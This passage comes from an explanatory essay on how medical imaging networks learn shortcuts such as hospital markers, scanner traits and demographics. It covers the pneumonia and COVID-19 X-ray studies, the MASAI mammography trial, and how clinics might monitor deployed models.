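The pooled score would still mislead a buyer. Zech and colleagues set the threshold separately for each test set so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases. The network then wrongly flagged 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia in the pooled set, but 77% in the Indiana set. In Indiana, it wrongly flagged about 2,900 X-rays to catch 38 of 39 cases.

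The score of a network trained at the new hospital gives a rough idea of how much of a drop comes from harder patients or noisier labels. The Mount Sinai network scored 0.085 lower at NIH than at Mount Sinai. The network trained at NIH reached only 0.750 there, 0.052 below the Mount Sinai network's score at home, so more than half of the drop may have little to do with the change of hospital. In the other direction, the NIH network scored only 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at NIH, but 0.107 lower than the network trained at Mount Sinai. The comparison is imperfect because part of the home-trained network's score may come from shortcuts that work only at home, such as the difference between Mount Sinai's two makes of portable scanner.

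To isolate the effect of the hospital, Zech and colleagues also put together five cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In each cohort, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how they divided the cases between the hospitals. They then trained a network on each cohort.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
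|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better on new patients from the same hospitals when disease rates differed more between those hospitals. Predicting disease from the hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.50 (no better than chance) in the balanced cohort, 0.71 in the moderately unequal ones and 0.76 in the extreme ones.

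The scores rose whether pneumonia was more common at Mount Sinai or at NIH, which is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia. If Mount Sinai's patients simply looked sicker, a network that ignored the hospital might score higher in the first case, but it would score lower in the second. The experiment doesn't show which trace of the hospital the networks used, so the role of the metal token is still unknown.

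The evidence from Indiana is weaker because it includes only 39 pneumonia cases. The gains clearly didn't carry over, but the 95% interval for the lowest score (0.55 to 0.73) overlaps the one for the balanced cohort (0.65 to 0.82), so the networks trained on unequal cohorts may not have done worse there than the one trained on the balanced cohort.

### COVID-19 X-rays from journals and the web

In 2020, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In most of the training data, all the images with COVID-19 came from one source and all those without it came from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this worst-case confounding. Methods that remove information about the source can't help, because they would also remove information about the diagnosis.

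DeGrave and colleagues combined several kinds of test on networks of this type in a study released as a preprint in 2020 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They had to rebuild the networks because the original teams had published instructions instead of trained models. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that the same instructions can produce a range of models because training involves chance. The team therefore audited hundreds of variants.

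The preprint describes two datasets. Dataset I imitates the published studies. Its 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and its 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from the NIH. Dataset II was meant to be fairer, with all its images from the Valencia region of Spain. It drew on 1,596 images from COVID-19 patients at several hospitals and 96,270 earlier images from a single hospital.

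Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. The preprint measures performance by AUC, and the loss is presumably measured from chance level. In the university's account (Allen School, 2021), accuracy fell by half, which would be a different result. Networks trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I, although the researchers had expected images from one region to contain fewer confounders.

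They then tested other explanations for the fall. To check whether large networks were especially prone to shortcuts, they tried an older, simpler network and a plain linear classifier built on 1,024 ready-made features, and both showed the same gap. Training the network to predict one diagnosis instead of 15 didn't help either.

The labels were a more serious alternative explanation for the gap. An X-ray in a journal figure probably shows visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with a clear chest X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

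These checks alone don't establish the researchers' conclusion that spurious correlations are the best explanation. The signs of disease a radiologist notes may be much fainter than those in a journal figure, and images copied from websites may differ in quality from hospital files. The researchers also needed evidence about which cues the networks used.

### From heat maps to swapped markers

The saliency maps highlighted the lungs in some X-rays and, in others, side markers, arrows that appeared only in the images from journals and websites, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look at these areas for signs of COVID-19. Because a map can highlight a marker that the network ignores, the researchers used the maps to identify features the network might rely on.

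They also trained two image generators. One turned X-rays without COVID-19 into ones that looked like they came from the COVID-19 collection, and the other did the reverse. Converting an image and then reversing the conversion had to restore the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added and removed side markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

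The generators learned how the two collections differ, not what a particular classifier uses. When the researchers ran their classifiers on the converted images, the predictions reliably switched, so the classifiers respond to something the generators changed. But because the lungs and the markers changed together, the test doesn't show which mattered.

DeGrave and colleagues swapped only the side markers between an X-ray from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. In the pair for which the preprint gives figures, the predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the patient without the disease, which is about a millionfold increase in the odds. For the patient with the disease, the log odds fell by 5.63, which reduced the odds to about 1/280 of their previous value. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these raised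 the first patient's odds as much, and none lowered the second patient's odds as much.

The maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to be higher in COVID-19 images. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700, again more than nearly all the random patches did.

This is much better evidence than the fall in the score. The marker contains no information about the patient's lungs, and the control shows that the networks didn't respond this strongly to just any edit. But a single pair of images can't show how often the marker determines a diagnosis. Even a millionfold change in the predicted odds may leave a healthy patient below the threshold if those odds started out tiny.

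### Shortcuts that survive the move

DeGrave and colleagues found that some cues keep working at a new hospital, including the patient's sex and the projection (the direction of the X-ray beam).

Suppose technicians at both the old and the new hospital take X-rays from front to back for 70% of COVID-19 patients and 30% of other patients. A model that detects only the beam direction would have an AUC of 0.70 at both hospitals. External validation would show no drop in AUC, even though the model has learned nothing about the disease. A good external score therefore rules out only shortcuts that don't work at the new hospital.

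Half of the networks' performance disappeared at new hospitals, and some of the remaining half may come from cues such as sex. The researchers conclude from these two results that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the performance. This is plausible, but they had no estimate of how much of the loss might be due to fainter disease or different image quality, or of how much of the remaining half came from sex or projection. Testing the networks on patients matched for sex and projection would have helped them estimate the effect of those cues.

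There is little sign that doctors relied on these networks. The Allen School reports that several hospitals had installed at least one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. Most doctors diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

The researchers recommend that every hospital in future studies contribute patients both with and without the disease. This would at least keep a network from predicting the label perfectly from the hospital alone. In the pneumonia study, though, each hospital contributed both, and the networks still used the hospital to make predictions.

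### Repairs that worked in Boston

A fix that removes a known shortcut may not work at another hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this for demographic shortcuts in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex combined with race), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. They then tested the networks on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

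They mainly measured how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. If a network misses an enlarged heart in 30% of young patients and 10% of old ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. For one task, deciding whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, they counted sick patients whom the network called healthy. With ordinary training, the gaps between age groups reached 30 points.

Yang and colleagues also trained probes to read the patient's attributes from each network's hidden factors. Networks that contained more information about an attribute tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age in detecting any abnormality and 0.59 for sex in diagnosing a collapsed lung. They interpret this as a sign of demographic shortcuts, but acknowledge that a network may contain such information without using it. A gap can also arise without a shortcut, for example if the disease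 is more advanced in older patients and therefore easier to see.

Methods such as giving rare groups more weight and adversarial removal reduced the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUC. The networks' ranking by AUC mostly held at the other hospitals, but their ranking by gap did not. For fluid around the lungs and age, networks with smaller gaps in Boston also had smaller gaps elsewhere (a correlation of 0.98). For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere (−0.50). Of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a weak positive one.

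This happened with one network that researchers trained on Stanford X-rays to detect any abnormality. At Stanford, it classified sick men and sick women as healthy almost equally often. On the Boston X-rays, this error became 0.8 points more common for men and 3.9 points more common for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The researchers had trained the network without any repair, and its errors happened to be balanced at Stanford.

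A developer with only the first hospital's data can still make smaller gaps at other hospitals more likely. Yang and colleagues compared ways of choosing a network over 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the network whose hidden factors contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Adversarial removal also did best on average among the training methods. The advantage may be modest, since Trafton, in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, describes these networks as only slightly fairer on new patients than the alternatives.

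However, networks with smaller gaps between groups in how often they missed disease were often less evenly calibrated, so a predicted risk of 20% could correspond to different actual risks in different groups.

Later models have the same difficulty. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a foundation model on five international collections of chest X-rays. The model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and the differences between groups were larger than for radiologists who read the same kind of images. This comparison makes it less likely that the disease was harder to see in those groups, though different cases may be hard for a network and a radiologist.

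Local patients can also differ in ways unrelated to shortcuts. *The Case for Local AI Development* (2026) discusses software for detecting tuberculosis and silicosis (lung scarring from inhaled dust) in former miners in southern Africa. A network trained where almost nobody has silicosis might mistake the scars for tuberculosis even if it uses only the lungs in the image. The remedy would be to train it on X-rays of miners, since removing a cue would not correct this error.

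### A trial with 100,000 women

All these studies apply a network to stored images, whereas a randomised trial tests what happens to patients when doctors use the network. The best-known example in imaging is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. The trial randomly assigned each woman's mammogram to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading supported by a program called Transpara.

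The program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the program also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with the program and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with the program. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) reports a later analysis in which screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%.

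The trial's final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. This matters because finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer are missed. The group with the program had 12% fewer interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a reduction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to test whether the program makes interval cancers meaningfully more common, and they found that it doesn't.

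Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 6.7 percentage points higher than the 73.8% that epocrates gives for standard reading (p = 0.031). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a specificity of 98.5% in both groups, so the program didn't catch more cancers by sending more healthy women for further tests.

Standard reading finds 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women, or 73.8% of the total, so it misses roughly 1.8. Reading with the program finds 6.4, or 80.5% of the total, and misses roughly 1.6. The program finds 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer come to light before the next appointment. The remaining extra cancers might have been found at a later screening, or might never have caused harm. The European paper argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had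 not spread to the lymph nodes. Results from later screening rounds would help to settle this.

MASAI is good evidence that this way of reading mammograms works at least as well as the standard one in the Swedish programme, but it doesn't show which cues Transpara uses. Suppose a clinic sends women with a family history of breast cancer to one machine, and Transpara gives higher scores to images with that machine's noise. More of these women's mammograms would then be read by two radiologists instead of one, who might find more cancers. The benefit in the trial would be real even though part of it came from a confounder.

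The program gives some protection against this by marking findings for radiologists to check. They may notice when a high score comes with no lesion, but they can't see why a mammogram with a tumour got a low score.

### Proven outcomes or an explanation

Researchers disagree about whether it matters which cues a program uses if patients do better with it. Alex John London (2019) and Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) put validation above explanation. (Ghassemi is also the senior author of the study by Yang and colleagues.) DeGrave and colleagues instead call explainable AI a prerequisite for using such systems in the clinic.

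One reason to judge a network by patient outcomes is that patients care about them. A trial also includes effects that no study of the network can reveal, such as a radiologist paying less attention after a low score. Explanations can be wrong too, and a doctor may trust a network because its heat map highlights the lung when the network relies on a drainage tube in the same place.

The argument for explaining how a model works is that its good results may depend on conditions that can change. The COVID-19 networks scored well on held-out images because the side markers matched the diagnosis, and a test at another hospital would have missed some of their other shortcuts. A randomised trial is stricter than either of these tests, but its result may also depend on the hospitals and equipment involved.

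Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, make a different objection. They assume for the sake of argument that a system is more accurate and reliable than any doctor. A doctor would then be obliged, other things being equal, to follow its verdict, as a general practitioner would follow a specialist's. But patient-centred medicine requires doctor and patient to weigh the reasons together, which they can't do if nobody can say what the verdict is based on. This objection would apply even to a network that uses only evidence of disease, so removing shortcuts would not answer it.

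The argument about shortcuts is easier to test, because it leads to different predictions about what happens when conditions change.

### A new scanner after the trial

Suppose two programs each detect 80% of breast cancers in a trial. One responds only to lesions, while the other also responds to image noise from the machine used to scan high-risk women. The trial's results don't reveal this difference. When the clinic replaces that machine a year later, the second program stops giving those women higher scores and may detect fewer of their cancers.

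Someone who relies only on outcomes would need new evidence for the new scanner. Another trial is hardly practical because a clinic may change its equipment while waiting for the final results. MASAI published its interim results in 2023 and its final results in 2026.

An explanation would help if it revealed the dependence on noise before the clinic bought the new scanner. DeGrave and colleagues managed something like this with side markers, because people can see a marker and cut it out. Scanner noise is harder to find this way, and a heat map or a list of named features might well miss it. Even the program that responds only to lesions could fail on the new scanner if small tumours look different there, so knowing that a program uses evidence of disease doesn't guarantee that it will recognise that evidence in an unfamiliar image.

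In this case, neither a past trial nor the usual explanations are enough. The disagreement is sharpest over heat maps and similar tools that describe a network's reasoning, and much smaller over edits to the image. Swapping the markers in an X-ray explains something about the network, but it also tests how the network behaves under changed conditions, so people who demand validation should welcome it.

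The software can also change while the scanner stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of Transpara on stored Norwegian mammograms. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the shares were nearly the same (45.0% and 44.5%). Under MASAI's rules, a second radiologist reads any exam that scores 10, so the newer version would send more cancers to double reading. That may be an improvement, but MASAI didn't test version 2.1.

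### What monitoring could catch

Yang and colleagues want hospitals that use a model to keep checking its performance, both overall and for each group of patients, and to track patients' outcomes. They write that the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't require external validation of such models and relies on the developer's assessment. Trafton reports that the agency had approved 882 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology.

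When a clinic replaces a scanner, it can compare the share of women who score 10 before and after the change, without waiting for diagnoses. If that share halves within a week, something is wrong with the program or the comparison. For example, the clinic may now be scanning a different group of women. An unchanged share doesn't prove that the program still works, because it could be giving high scores to the wrong women.

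The number of cancers found is a better measure, but it takes a long time to reveal a problem. At MASAI's rate of 6.4 per 1,000, a clinic that screens 10,000 women expects to find 64 cancers, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about eight. If a new scanner cut the rate to 5.0 per 1,000, the clinic would find about 50. It would miss more than a fifth of the cancers it would otherwise have found, yet chance could plausibly explain the drop. Interval cancers take even longer to reveal a problem, because they appear only in the months and years after the appointment.

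A clinic could shorten the wait by having two radiologists read every mammogram from the new scanner for the first few months, regardless of the program's score. The radiologists would be more likely to find cancers that the program had scored low. The clinic could then compare how often such cancers occur on the old and new scanners, without needing to know which property of the new scanner caused the problem.

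A shortcut that keeps working is harder to catch. If a program gives young women low scores because cancer is rarer at their age, replacing the scanner doesn't affect the shortcut, and the total number of cancers found stays steady. Separate figures for young women could reveal the problem, but a clinic that finds only a handful of cancers a year in that group may need many years of records to distinguish the problem from chance.
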